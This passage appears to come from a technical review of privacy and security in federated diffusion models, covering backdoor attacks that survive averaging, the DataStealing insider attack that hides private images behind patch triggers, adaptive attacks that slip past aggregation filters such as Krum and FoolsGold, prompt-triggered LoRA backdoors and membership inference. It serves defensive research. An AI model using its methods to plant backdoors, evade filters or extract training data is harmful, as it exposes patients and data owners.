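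### One fifth of an update, or nearly the whole model

So far the attacker has controlled the entire training run. In a federation, the backdoor also has to survive averaging. Suppose that five clients have equal amounts of data and all take part in every round. Starting from the global model θ_r, a malicious client trains a backdoored model X and uploads it. If the other four clients' updates are Δ_k, FedAvg gives

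θ_{r+1} = θ_r + (1/5)(X − θ_r) + (1/5) Σ Δ_k

Only one fifth of the malicious change survives. Because a network's output isn't proportional to its weights, that fifth may produce no backdoor at all, rather than a trigger that works one time in five. In the classifier experiments in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, averaging cancelled most of a single ordinary malicious update, and the rest soon disappeared from the global model.

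That paper's answer was model replacement. The client enlarges its change fivefold and uploads θ_r + 5(X − θ_r), so that the average becomes

θ_{r+1} = X + (1/5) Σ Δ_k

If the honest updates are small, this is almost exactly X. For example, if one parameter is currently 2 and the attacker, one of five clients, wants it to be 3, an ordinary upload of 3 moves the average to only 2.2 when the other four stay at 2. With enlargement, the attacker uploads 7 and the average becomes 3. But if the honest clients are still learning and each moves to 1.5, the same upload gives an average of 2.6.

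The approximation therefore works best late in training. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) justifies it by assuming that the global model has almost converged, so every honest client returns nearly the model it received. But it is enough for the honest updates to cancel out when summed, even if they point in different directions. To reach X exactly, the attacker would have to know the other clients' updates in advance and subtract them.

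Enlarging updates can make backdoor attacks on classifiers much more effective. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected ten clients per round, so full replacement required a tenfold enlargement. Without any defence, plain BadNets succeeded 9 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, no better than chance, while the tenfold version succeeded 100 per cent of the time and reduced ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point. But *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) reports that enlarging weights five or ten times improved the attack only slightly and reduced accuracy. Enlargement also makes an update easier to notice. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) considers a server that caps the size of each update, and an attacker who trains within the cap.

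In a small federation, an attacker may not need to enlarge its update. If each client took one plain gradient step per round, FedAvg would be equivalent to central training on everyone's data. A malicious client with a fifth of the data could then poison half of its own share, or 10 per cent of the total, which is twice what BadDiffusion usually needed on CIFAR-10. With many local steps per round the equivalence is only approximate, so this calculation makes the attack plausible but doesn't show that it would work. It also suggests that the one-fifth figure understates the influence of a client that attacks in every round, because each new update reinforces the effect of earlier ones.

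### Why backdoors fade

If the attacker stops attacking, honest clients keep training the same weights. Their data contain no triggers, so their training doesn't reinforce the backdoor, and updates that improve the main task gradually overwrite it. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares this with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

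One backdoor attack was designed to slow forgetting by teaching the model the trigger in overlapping pieces. It split a small white pattern into four blocks and gave each of 14 malicious clients a different combination of one, two or three blocks. Each client submitted a single enlarged update, and only the full pattern served as the trigger at test time. After 120 further rounds, the success rate was between 9 and 57 percentage points higher than that of an earlier attack that gave each malicious client only one piece. However, the attack required 14 of the 100 clients to be malicious.

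Wang and colleagues developed a longer-lasting backdoor. They kept adjusting the trigger to make the classifier's outputs with and without it as different as possible. They reasoned that honest training erodes a backdoor less if the backdoor has little in common with the main task. In a test on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, they removed the attackers after 400 rounds of training. The backdoors from BadNets and another established attack gradually faded, while the new one stayed effective for more than 1,000 rounds.

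Honest training may weaken a backdoor less in a diffusion model than in a classifier. A dog photograph with a trigger square in the corner still looks mostly like other dog photographs, so each honest round that trains a classifier to recognise dogs also tends to weaken the trigger. Noise with a TrojDiff-style trigger looks unlike any noise that honest clients use at the same timestep, so their training may counteract the backdoor less directly. However, all timesteps share the same weights, so honest updates could still damage the backdoor indirectly. We can't tell from the classifier studies which effect is stronger.

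Attackers also face a trade-off between durability and stealth when they choose the size of the malicious change. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts backdoors by how far the malicious updates lie from the honest ones. Further training on clean data removes backdoors that involved only a small change, while larger changes survive it better but are easier for the server to spot as outliers. In one test, a single malicious client out of 20 planted a simple backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier, and a special fine-tuning procedure on 2,000 clean images removed it.

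### Earlier attacks on federated image generators

Before anyone attacked a federated diffusion model, Ruinan Jin and Xiaoxiao Li attacked generative adversarial networks (GANs) that clients had trained together on medical images. A GAN trains a generator, which makes images, against a discriminator, which tries to distinguish them from real ones. The clients shared only their generators and kept their discriminators, which see the private images, to themselves.

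Jin and Li's 2022 paper, *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, describes an experiment in which each of four clients had 1,000 photographs of skin lesions. One malicious client pasted the same 16-by-16-pixel patch of random colours onto all its images, covering 0.39 per cent of each. It otherwise followed the training procedure and didn't enlarge its updates. After 200 rounds, the FID was 394, compared with 122 without the attack, and the generated pictures were useless.

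The patch disrupted training through the discriminator. The malicious client's discriminator learned that real images have a patch and generated ones don't, and its loss fell almost to zero. From then on, it gave the generator no useful information about what skin looks like. That client's generator deteriorated, and averaging spread the damage to the other clients.

Jin and Li (2023), in *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, repeated the attack on skin images and chest X-rays with patches of several sizes. For benign skin lesions, a 32-by-32 patch raised the perceptual distance between generated and real images by 54 per cent. They also tested whether the synthetic images helped to train a diagnostic classifier. With 500 real skin images per class, the classifier was 73 per cent accurate, and adding synthetic images from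 a federation with a defence raised this to 80 per cent. When there were more than 200 real images per class, adding images from the attacked federation made the classifier perform worse than training it on real images alone.

As a defence, clients reported their generators' training losses so that the server could give less weight to any client whose loss was repeatedly an outlier. In the 2022 study, this brought the FID back to 132. Adding a more stable training method lowered it to 103, which is better than the original unattacked model, but part of that gain probably came from the training method rather than from stopping the attack.

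These experiments show that one client in four can ruin a shared image generator without enlarging its updates, but they are weak evidence about backdoors in diffusion models. Jin and Li call their attack a backdoor, but it spoils all the output without a trigger, so anyone who looked at the images would notice. It also depends on training the generator against a discriminator, which a diffusion model doesn't have. A client that pasted patches onto its images while training a diffusion model would more likely teach the model to draw some images with patches.

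The defence may not carry over either. Jin and Li assume that trusted hardware makes every client train correctly and report its true loss. A client has to change its training code to plant a BadDiffusion backdoor, and a client that can do that can also report a false loss. Even its true loss might look normal, because noise is easy to predict when the target is always the same picture.

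## Whether one client can plant backdoors that survive averaging and filtering

The malicious client in Jin and Li's GAN experiments could only spoil the shared image generator, but the insider in *DataStealing* needs a working generator to hide private images in and collect them from after its release. The backdoor must therefore survive averaging with the honest clients' updates, get past any filter on the server, and remain in the model until release. It must also leave ordinary images good enough for the federation to release the model. Gan and colleagues tested each of these conditions, and nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on a federated diffusion model since.

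### A separate trigger for every image

Earlier diffusion backdoors mostly connected one trigger to one target. An insider who wants a thousand pictures needs a thousand triggers that the model can tell apart. Gan and colleagues make them from small square patches. On a 32-by-32 image they mark out 225 possible positions, a 15-by-15 grid, and each trigger has patches at two of them. The number of possible pairs is

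225 × 224 / 2 = 25,200

Three patches per trigger would give about 1.87 million combinations (the paper's figure of more than 2 million is slightly too high). Each private image gets its own pair of positions, and training then follows the TrojDiff method with many triggers and targets instead of one. This suits an insider who can't take files home, since anyone who remembers the grid layout can redraw every trigger later.

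On CIFAR-10, single-pixel patches failed, apparently because the model couldn't distinguish them from noise. Patches of 3 by 3 pixels worked best, and larger ones gave steadily worse copies.

### Five clients, one of them malicious

Gan and colleagues simulated five clients, one of them malicious, on four graphics cards. The attacker tried to steal 1,000 private images from CIFAR-10, 500 from CelebA (celebrity faces at 64 by 64 pixels) and 50 from LSUN Bedroom (photographs of bedrooms at 256 by 256). Each attack started from a working model. For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, they first trained one across the clients without the attack, for 2,000 and 1,200 rounds respectively. For LSUN Bedroom, they used weights that Ho and colleagues had published. The attack then ran for 300 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 150 on each of the other two. The attacker took part throughout and knew the number of clients.

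"One in five" slightly understates this attacker's influence. In the main experiments the clients had unequal amounts of data, and the malicious one held 22 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images and 28 per cent of the faces.

The malicious client also trained on each private image many times. Private images with their triggers made up half of every batch, so at 10,000 images per round, each of the 1,000 CIFAR-10 targets appeared about five times a round, or 1,500 times over the whole attack. The counts are the same for faces and bedrooms.

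Gan and colleagues measured the theft by generating 20 images per trigger and computing the mean squared error against the private original. A model without a backdoor has an error of 0.1428 on CIFAR-10, 0.1507 on faces and 0.2594 on bedrooms, so an attack that ends near these values has failed. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as these figures suggest, an error of 0.007 means that a typical pixel is off by about 8 per cent of the full range, which would leave most pictures easily recognisable.

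The paper doesn't report what share of the images were reproduced well, so its average could combine near-perfect copies with complete failures. Its sample pictures also make the attacks look slightly better than they are, because they show the generated image closest to the original. An attacker who no longer has the original can't choose that way, but could compare the 20 outputs for one trigger and keep what they have in common.

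### How a server can filter updates

Plain FedAvg accepts every update. Robust aggregation rules drop or down-weight updates that look suspicious, usually because they are far from the others. The rules that Gan and colleagues tested were designed with classifiers in mind.

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) describes Krum as a rule that selects the update closest to its neighbours. Each update is a list of numbers, so the server can measure the distance between two updates as if they were points in space. With five clients, of whom one may be malicious, Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours. The server uses the update with the lowest score as the result of the round and discards the other four. Multi-Krum computes the same scores but averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. An update enlarged fivefold lies far from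 the rest, so it scores badly under both rules.

FoolsGold is designed to stop an attacker who runs many fake clients that all push the model in the same direction. The server compares the directions of the clients' accumulated updates and gives less weight to clients that resemble each other too closely. This is poorly suited to stopping a single malicious client, which has no accomplices to resemble, and it may reduce the weight of honest clients with similar data.

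RFA replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. If three clients send 1, 2 and 3, the mean and the median are both 2. If the third client sends 300 instead, the mean rises to 101 and the median stays at 2. An attacker therefore gains very little by enlarging an update that is already far from the others.

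Gan and colleagues also tested a newer rule, Multi-metrics, which scores each update on several distance measures at once.

### What got through

On unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 data, poisoned data alone failed even under plain averaging, reducing the error only from 0.1428 to 0.1226. About 11 per cent of all the training images carried a trigger, whereas 5 per cent was usually enough for BadDiffusion in central training. But BadDiffusion had to teach the model only one picture, while this attack had to teach it 1,000, so the result doesn't rule out that one client could plant a single picture just by poisoning its data. On bedrooms, with only 50 targets, poisoned data alone reduced the error from 0.2594 to 0.0969, which brought the outputs closer to the targets but still left them poor copies on average.

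The CIFAR-10 error dropped to 0.0069 when the client multiplied its update by five, as in model-replacement attacks on classifiers. One client can therefore hide a thousand images in the shared model if there is no filter.

The filters changed the outcome a lot. Each cell in this CIFAR-10 table lists the FID of ordinary images, then the error of the stolen images. Before the attack, these values were 6.24 and 0.1428.

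| Server's rule | Poisoned data only | Update enlarged fivefold | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg (no filter) | 6.87 / 0.1226 | 12.86 / 0.0069 | 12.93 / 0.0117 |
| Krum | 10.09 / 0.1480 | 8.29 / 0.1454 | 30.68 / 0.0861 |
| Multi-Krum | 6.20 / 0.1427 | 6.23 / 0.1426 | 8.23 / 0.1271 |
| FoolsGold | 7.70 / 0.1238 | 459.64 / 0.3124 | 24.21 / 0.0129 |
| RFA | 6.72 / 0.1241 | 6.12 / 0.1194 | 8.22 / 0.1233 |
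| Multi-metrics | 7.09 / 0.1213 | 70.98 / 0.1685 | 15.04 / 0.0328 |

Under Multi-Krum, the model attacked with the enlarged update was almost indistinguishable from an unattacked one, so the filter must have rejected nearly every malicious update. Under FoolsGold, the enlarged update wrecked the model. Gan and colleagues attribute such collapses to enlarging the update by a large, fixed factor, to which diffusion training is very sensitive. The likely mechanism is overshooting, because a factor of five is right only if the attacker has a fifth of the weight in the average. If an attacker with half the weight uploads 7 to move a parameter from 2 to 3, the parameter moves to 4.5 instead, assuming the other clients stay at 2. Ruining the model would serve an attacker who wants to sabotage it, but not one who wants to use it to steal data.

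Gan and colleagues therefore designed an adaptive attack, AdaSCP. It alters only part of the network and adjusts how much it enlarges the changes according to whether the server seems to have accepted the previous update. The malicious updates initially lay about 6.7 times as far out as the honest ones but moved closer over the following rounds. Adjusting the enlargement helped more than restricting the changes to part of the network. Averaged over the six rules, the restriction alone lowered the error from 0.149 to 0.130, and adding the adjustment lowered it to 0.074.

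The adaptive attack got past FoolsGold and mostly past Multi-metrics. It partly succeeded against Krum, but image quality fell sharply. Multi-Krum and RFA mostly blocked it, with errors about the same as for poisoned data without any filter.

The results for faces were similar but more worrying, because the stolen images were good and the ordinary ones lost little quality. The adaptive attack had an error of 0.0082 under plain averaging, 0.0103 under FoolsGold and 0.0104 under Multi-metrics, with FIDs between 7.0 and 7.6, compared with 6.0 before the attack. Multi-Krum again kept the error high, at 0.1312. RFA was less effective on faces, where the simple fivefold enlargement reduced the error to 0.0858, lower than with the adaptive attack.

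Gan and colleagues repeated the adaptive attack on three different random divisions of the data. For CIFAR-10, the average errors barely changed. For faces, the mean error over all six rules was 0.066, compared with 0.050 in the main run, so the main run somewhat favored the attacker. Under Multi-Krum, the average error for faces was 0.1507, the same as for an unattacked model.

No attack produced good copies on average for the bedroom images. The adaptive attack's best error was 0.0544, so a typical pixel was off by nearly a quarter of the range. Gan and colleagues take the bedroom results as evidence that their attack works best on high-resolution images. Their attack had the lowest average error of those they compared, but under RFA it did worse than data poisoning alone.

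Krum sometimes worked worse than no filter. One attack in the comparison keeps its update within a fixed distance of the global model. On faces, it achieved nothing under plain averaging (0.1516) but reached 0.0462 under Krum. This is probably because Krum uses only one client's update each round, so when it selects the malicious client, no honest updates dilute the backdoor.

It is unclear whether uneven data help or hinder the attacker. Gan and colleagues write that evenly distributed data make the defences easier to defeat. This was true for simple enlargement, which got past Multi-metrics with an error of 0.0047. But the adaptive attack did slightly worse on even data, with a mean error of 0.070 against 0.062 on uneven data over the five rules tested on both, mainly because FoolsGold worked better against it. For classifiers, *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning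 in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) reports an attack that bypassed existing defences especially well when clients held different kinds of data. Hospitals' data are bound to differ, but hospitals shouldn't rely on that difference for protection.

### Patience helps the attacker, and so does staying to the end

Multi-Krum delayed the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 but didn't prevent it. When Gan and colleagues ran the attack for 1,500 rounds instead of 300, the error under Multi-Krum fell to 0.0088. The FID was only 8.55, so the slow attack also damaged image quality less than the quick one under FoolsGold.

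This was a single experiment with one rule on one dataset. Gan and colleagues expect that RFA would fail too, but they report no long run against it. An operator also probably wouldn't keep training for 1,500 rounds after the model had become good, given that training it took 2,000. An attacker could start earlier, while honest clients are still making large changes, but replacing the global model is less exact then.

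The attacker also has to remain active until shortly before the model's release. When Gan and colleagues continued training a model attacked under FedAvg with only honest clients, the backdoors remained usable for about 100 rounds. After that, the error rose above 0.1, a level at which they consider the backdoors almost ineffective, while the quality of ordinary images improved.

These backdoors faded much faster than the classifier backdoor that Wang and colleagues designed, which still worked more than 1,000 rounds after the attackers had left. They faded even though honest clients never train on noise that contains the triggers, which might have been expected to preserve them. The comparison is loose, because Wang and colleagues optimised their attack for durability, and their classifier had to retain only one wrong label, while the diffusion model had to retain a thousand pictures. Still,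 the result is evidence against the idea that diffusion backdoors are especially durable.

A simple defence might be to finish with a hundred or so rounds of clean training, but the server's operator doesn't know which client is malicious. If they did, they could have excluded that client from the start. The clean rounds therefore require either participants whom everyone trusts or a trusted dataset on the server that is large enough to train on.

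### Capping updates and adding noise

The adaptive attack relies on comparing the client's uploaded update with the global model the server returns. Its designers acknowledge that a server can disrupt this comparison by capping the size of updates or adding noise to them, which are also the basic steps in training with differential privacy.

Gan and colleagues left such defences out of their main comparison because they found that the defences ruin diffusion training. When they capped the size of updates during the initial clean training, the CIFAR-10 model ended with an FID of 80.82, far worse than the 6.24 it reached without a cap. But this is one result for one way of applying a cap. Honest clients make their largest changes early in training, so a cap hurts most then. The attack began after the model had nearly converged, when honest changes are small. A server could wait until then to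 introduce the cap, but the paper does not report testing this.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a late cap might work. The attack that keeps its updates within a fixed distance behaves much as an attacker would have to under a cap. On CIFAR-10, its error stayed between 0.122 and 0.125 under all six rules, so it planted almost no backdoor in 300 rounds. The patient attack on Multi-Krum is a reason not to rely on this result for longer runs.

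Another defence, FLTrust, has the server compute its own update from a small trusted dataset. The server weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's update, and rescales it to the same length so that a client gains nothing by enlarging it. Perifanis and Pavlidis tested FLTrust on a classifier of simple sketches, using a trusted set of 1,000 sketches and ten clients that trained only the last layer. With three malicious clients, the backdoor worked 21.9 per cent of the time under FedAvg and 1.8 per cent under FLTrust, with no measurable loss of accuracy. Gan and colleagues didn't test FLTrust, and it may not suit a diffusion model, because rescaling every update could do the same kind of damage as a cap. The hospitals would also have to agree on some real scans to give the server.

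### How much damage an operator would see

Gan and colleagues describe the loss in ordinary image quality as slight. Across the six server rules, the adaptive attack raised the FID by an average of 1.73 on faces and 10.31 on CIFAR-10. "Slight" is fair for the faces, but the CIFAR-10 FID more than doubled. Their summary omits the bedrooms, where the average FID rose from 9.84 to 29.07. Part of that increase was unrelated to the backdoor, since the bedroom FID rose to 12 or 13 during the extra training even when Krum or Multi-Krum kept the enlarged update out.

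An operator who tracked the FID from round to round would probably notice a jump from 6 to 13, but one who saw only the final score might not, because published FIDs for federated CIFAR-10 models range from about 6 to well over 20, depending on how uneven the clients' data are. Calculating FID also requires real images, which a federation's server normally doesn't have. The clients could calculate it on their own data and report the results, which would work as long as the malicious client's report had little influence.

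Gan and colleagues got better copies when they targeted fewer images, and found copying increasingly difficult as the number grew. An insider who wanted ten particular scans would therefore be harder to defend against than one who wanted a thousand. The researchers also found that the FID tends to stay fairly high after a successful theft, so even a modest theft may leave a trace in the image quality. The paper refers to stealing thousands of images, but its main experiments attempted at most 1,000.

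### Whether a classifier would have been safer

Gan and colleagues say their results reveal greater privacy vulnerabilities in federated diffusion models than in classifiers, but they didn't test a classifier themselves. They compare their results with published gradient-inversion attacks on classifiers, so the attackers differ as well as the models. In gradient inversion, a server studies updates that honest clients send, whereas in *DataStealing* an insider already has the images and controls the training.

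A matched experiment would keep the insider, the five clients, the data and the filters, but replace the diffusion model with a classifier and let the insider try any method of extracting the images. Reading them from the predicted labels would take thousands of queries for each small image. However, the federation in this scenario releases the model's weights, so the insider could try to store the images in the classifier's weights without using its outputs. Nobody has measured whether images stored that way would survive averaging better or worse than the backdoors in a diffusion model.

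Backdoors seem to survive averaging in diffusion models under much the same conditions as in classifiers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, concludes that training a local model with a backdoor and submitting it unchanged doesn't work in ordinary federated learning. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* had already shown that the attack works if the client enlarges the update. Gan and colleagues found both results in diffusion models.

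The diffusion model was harder to backdoor than a classifier in one respect. An attack that evades filters on classifiers by replacing only a few critical layers almost entirely failed to plant a backdoor on CIFAR-10, and under Krum it raised the FID to 132. Gan and colleagues tested a modified version of the attack, though. The original chooses layers by testing how much each one contributes to the backdoor, which takes too long with a slow image generator, so they used a different criterion.

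The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's. An attacker can use a backdoor in a federated diffusion model to extract many recognisable pictures of their choice, and nobody has shown the same for a federated classifier. This makes the possible harm greater, but it doesn't show that diffusion models are easier to attack.

### One attacker in five

In a network of phones, it is unrealistic to assume that a fifth of the participants are malicious and that they take part in every round. Chen and colleagues criticised attack papers for assuming this, but the assumption is still common. *XFED* (2026), on attacks against federated classifiers, uses 20 per cent malicious clients as its default. In a consortium of five hospitals, however, a single attacker already makes up a fifth of the participants. The set-up of Gan and colleagues resembles the five-site brain-scan federation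 of Shaji and colleagues.

The attack also worked with eight and ten clients under plain averaging. The errors were 0.0182 and 0.0177, compared with 0.0117 for five clients. Under plain averaging, the attacker can make up for a smaller share by enlarging the update more. The paper reports no tests of the filters with more than five clients, and a heavily enlarged update should be easier to spot among more honest updates.

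Gan and colleagues also didn't examine an attacker who takes part only occasionally. If the server picks ten out of 100 clients at random each round, a given client participates once every ten rounds on average and contributes a tenth of the result when it does. Since these backdoors fade within about 100 rounds, the attacker would have to rebuild them gradually while they kept fading. The gradual attack on Multi-Krum shows that small gains can add up, but that attacker participated in all 1,500 rounds.

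### Checking the finished model

Some federations use secure aggregation to hide individual updates from the server. Flower, an open-source framework for federated learning, has an example project that does this while fine-tuning a diffusion model on photographs of flowers. Krum, Multi-Krum and FoolsGold can't work with secure aggregation in their usual forms because they compare individual updates. RFA can, because it is designed to find the geometric median from a series of secure averages.

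Such a federation could also examine the global model before releasing it. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains why detectors built for classifiers don't help much with this. A classifier has few labels, so a detector can take each one and search for a pattern that forces the model to choose it. An image generator has far too many possible outputs to search, and gradient-based methods work poorly across the many denoising steps between the starting noise and the picture.

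Newer detectors exploit how diffusion backdoors work. *A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling* (2026) describes one that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour at several timesteps, then generates a batch of images with it. If the images are all nearly identical, the model probably has a backdoor. To remove the backdoor, the method trains the model to respond to the trigger as a clean reference model would. In tests on backdoors such as BadDiffusion and TrojDiff, detection was close to 100 per cent accurate, the attacks' success rate fell to nearly zero, and the FID changed by less than 0.05.

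These were finished models, not federated ones, and the *DataStealing* backdoor could be hard to remove completely because it has up to a thousand triggers, each leading to a different picture. Finding one trigger would be enough to stop the release, but removing it might leave the others in place. The federation would also need a clean reference model. It could use a copy of the global model from before the attack, but only if it knew when the attack had started.

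The surest protection against this theft is still to release only generated images and keep the weights private, as Gan and colleagues point out.

### Text-to-image models and adapters

That protection would not stop a trigger in the prompt. Companies and hobbyists usually customise large text-to-image models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original network and trains a small adapter. For each weight matrix it modifies, the adapter contains two thin matrices whose product is added to the original weights. Clients could train such an adapter together with a fraction of the resources needed for a full model. Nobody seems to have published an attack on a text-to-image model fine-tuned this way across clients, so the evidence comes from related cases.

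An adapter trained by a single party can carry a backdoor. In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such an adapter for the widely used Stable Diffusion 1.5. It behaves normally for a prompt such as "a car" but draws the attacker's chosen object when the prompt contains a trigger such as "cool car". The attack succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary training on poisoned data succeeded only 5.4 per cent of the time, because the small adapter couldn't easily learn opposite responses to two such similar phrases. *LoRango* (2026) concerns hidden behaviour that requires two adapters to activate.

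These attackers distribute their adapters through sharing websites, where no honest client dilutes them, so the success rates don't apply to a federation. Many systems also average an adapter's two thin matrices separately, which isn't the same as averaging the changes they produce. If each matrix were a single number, and one client had 1 and 1 while another had 3 and 3, multiplying each pair would give changes of 1 and 9, with an average of 5. Averaging the matrices first gives 2 and 2, and a change of only 4. This could distort a backdoor contained in one client's adapter, along with everything the honest clients have learned.

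The closest federated attack, *BadPromptFL* (2025), targets models that match images with text but don't generate images. Clients jointly tune a set of learned prompts for such a model, and the attack reached high success rates with few malicious participants under several aggregation rules. For language models, *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that malicious and honest adapter updates differ enough for a server to separate them without seeing any data, and *Watch Out for the Lifespan* (2025) evaluates how long backdoors last when clients adapt a model with LoRA. A federation that fine-tunes an image generator could use the defence from *Safe-FedLLM*, but it would first have to test whether malicious adapters are as easy to distinguish from honest ones in image generators as they are in language models.

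## Whether diffusion models reveal membership more than classifiers do

Unlike a backdoor, which needs a client willing to cheat, membership inference needs only a curious client or server, because even an honestly trained model behaves a little differently on the records it was trained on. If a federation trained only on brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, for example, anyone who learned that a patient's scan was in the training data would also learn the patient's diagnosis.

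### Why training records stand out

A classifier usually gives the correct label a higher probability for images it trained on than for new ones. For example, it may give the label "dog" a probability of 99 per cent for a training photograph of a dog, but only 80 per cent for a new one. A diffusion model instead predicts the noise added to an image, and its error is lower for training images than for new ones.

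Do and Alabi (2026), in *DIME*, derived the reason from the training loss. Suppose a network fits its training images x_1, …, x_n as well as any function could. Given a noisy input x_t, it would predict

ε*(x_t, t) = (x_t − √ᾱ_t · Σ_i r_i · x_i) / √(1−ᾱ_t)

Here r_i is the probability that the noisy input came from training image x_i. These probabilities add up to one, and most of the probability goes to training images close to the input. The network in effect estimates the original image as an average of its training images, weighted by these probabilities, and treats the rest of the input as noise.

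In a simple example, each image is a single pixel and the training set contains two images, with values 2 and 6. At an early timestep, the noise might have a standard deviation of 0.1. If the attacker tests the training image 2 and adds noise of one standard deviation, the input is 2.1 (ignoring the slight shrinking of the image). The weighted average of the training images is practically 2, so the network predicts noise of (2.1 − 2)/0.1 = 1, which is correct. If the attacker tests a new image, 3, with the same noise, the input is 3.1. The nearest training image is still 2, so the network predicts noise of 11 instead of 1.

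This difference disappears at the last timestep, because the input is almost pure noise whichever image the attacker started from. Both predictions are then within about 0.01 of the true value.

Real networks don't fit their training images this closely, and one that did would generate only copies of them. At the earliest timesteps, the ideal prediction would jump abruptly as the input moved from near one training image to near another. Do and Alabi find that real networks don't reproduce these jumps well, so attacks tend to work best early in the schedule but not at its very beginning.

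*Adaptive Diffusion Freezing* (Guo, Han and Wu, 2026) treats this dependence on the timestep as the main difference between diffusion models and classifiers. Classifiers leak membership because they overfit in general, whereas a diffusion model can overfit a record badly at some timesteps while its average loss on that record looks normal. A developer who monitors only the average could therefore miss the leak.

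### An attack that uses only the loss

The simplest attack on a diffusion model has four steps:

1. Pick a timestep t and draw noise ε.
2. Mix the noise into the candidate image with the formula used in training, which gives x_t.
3. Run the network once and compute the squared error between its prediction and ε, averaged over all pixels.
4. Call the candidate a member if the error is below a cutoff.

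The cutoff determines the false-positive rate. An attacker who is willing to mislabel one non-member in a thousand as a member can compute the error for many images that were certainly not in the training data, then set the cutoff so that only 0.1 per cent of those errors fall below it.

Hu and Pang (2023), in *Membership Inference of Diffusion Models*, ran this attack on several kinds of diffusion model, each trained on only 1,000 photographs of faces at 64 by 64 pixels. The results for the standard model of Ho and colleagues depended heavily on the timestep:

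| Timestep | Members found at 1% false positives | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.4% | 22.5% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 99.5% | 80.8% |
| 600 | 18.8% | 4.3% |
| 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 999 | 1.7% | 0% |

Hu and Pang attribute the weaker result at timestep 0 to unstable training at that timestep. At timestep 600, a person can't recognise the face in the noisy picture, but the attack still correctly classified 81 per cent of an even mix of members and non-members. The noise that a diffusion model adds in training therefore doesn't protect privacy by itself.

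The attack also worked on another type of model, SMLD, finding 78.6 per cent of members at timestep 800 with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Its results were near chance at timesteps 0 and 200, which are noisier than step 800 because SMLD numbers its steps in the opposite direction, from the most noise to the least.

How far an attacker can trust a positive result depends on the false-positive rate and on how common members are among the candidates. Suppose the attacker tests 100,000 candidates, of whom 1 per cent are members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the attack at timestep 0 finds 225 of the 1,000 members (22.5 per cent) and wrongly flags 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so about 69 per cent of the candidates it flags are members. At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it finds 364 members but wrongly flags 990 non-members, and only 27 per cent of the flagged candidates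 are members. An attacker who already has reason to think that a patient took part starts with much better odds. If half the candidates are members, more than 99 per cent of those flagged at the 0.1 per cent rate are members.

Hu and Pang tested each model on 1,000 non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent means that one face was mistaken for a member. They also report results at 0.01 per cent, but 1,000 non-members are too few to measure a rate that low.

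The perfect scores also depended on the tiny training set. At timestep 200 and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, the attack found all the members when the training set had 1,000 images, more than 65 per cent when it had 10,000, and about 15 per cent when it had 30,000. Guessing would find 10 per cent. However, Hu and Pang trained every model for the same number of steps, so the models with more data were also trained on each image fewer times. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

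### Stronger attacks

The loss attack's result depends partly on which noise is drawn, because some noise is easier to predict. Two established attacks reduce this problem by comparing the model's predictions with each other. SecMI adds a little noise to the candidate image, removes it again and measures how far the result is from the starting point. PIA takes the noise the model predicts for the clean image, mixes that noise into the image at a later timestep, and checks whether the model predicts it again. In both attacks, the discrepancies tend to be smaller for members.

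*Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models* (Rao, Qu and Moyer, 2025) simplified this further with an attack called SimA, which gives the network the candidate image without added noise and measures the size of the noise the network predicts. For a training image, this size should be close to zero at early timesteps, because the weighted average of training images is almost exactly the candidate. For other images, the prediction points towards the nearest training images and is usually larger. SimA needs only one call to the network, though averaging over 10 or 30 noisy versions of the candidate usually gives better results.

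Do and Alabi point out a case that SimA gets wrong. If the training images are −1 and 1 and the candidate is 0, the weighted average is also 0. The predicted noise is zero and the candidate looks like a member, although both training images are a full unit away. The expected squared distance between the candidate and the training images that the network draws on has two parts:

expected squared distance = (distance to their average)² + spread around their average

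In this example, the first part is 0 and the second is 1. The DIME attack estimates both. It estimates the spread by shifting the input slightly in random directions and measuring how fast the network's prediction changes, and it sets each part's weight using records whose membership is already known.

Do and Alabi compared these attacks on five datasets. The table gives the share of members found at 1 per cent false positives, with the best setting of each attack:

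| Dataset | Training images | Loss attack | SimA | DIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25,000 | 6.6% | 17.0% | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25,000 | 9.4% | 19.0% | 26.9% |
| STL10-U (unlabelled photographs) | 10,000 | 52.1% | 80.9% | 98.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | 30,000 | 5.7% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| ImageNet | about 1.3 million | 1.6% | 9.3% | 15.3% |

These models had far more training data than Hu and Pang's 1,000 faces, so the leak isn't limited to very small datasets. But a 1 per cent false-positive rate is fairly high. If one candidate in 100 is a member, even the 50.8 per cent detection rate on CIFAR-10 means that only about a third of the flagged images are members. AUC alone would also have hidden much of the progress. On CIFAR-10, DIME's AUC was 0.94 and the loss attack's was 0.84, but DIME found almost eight times as many members at a 1 per cent false-positive rate.

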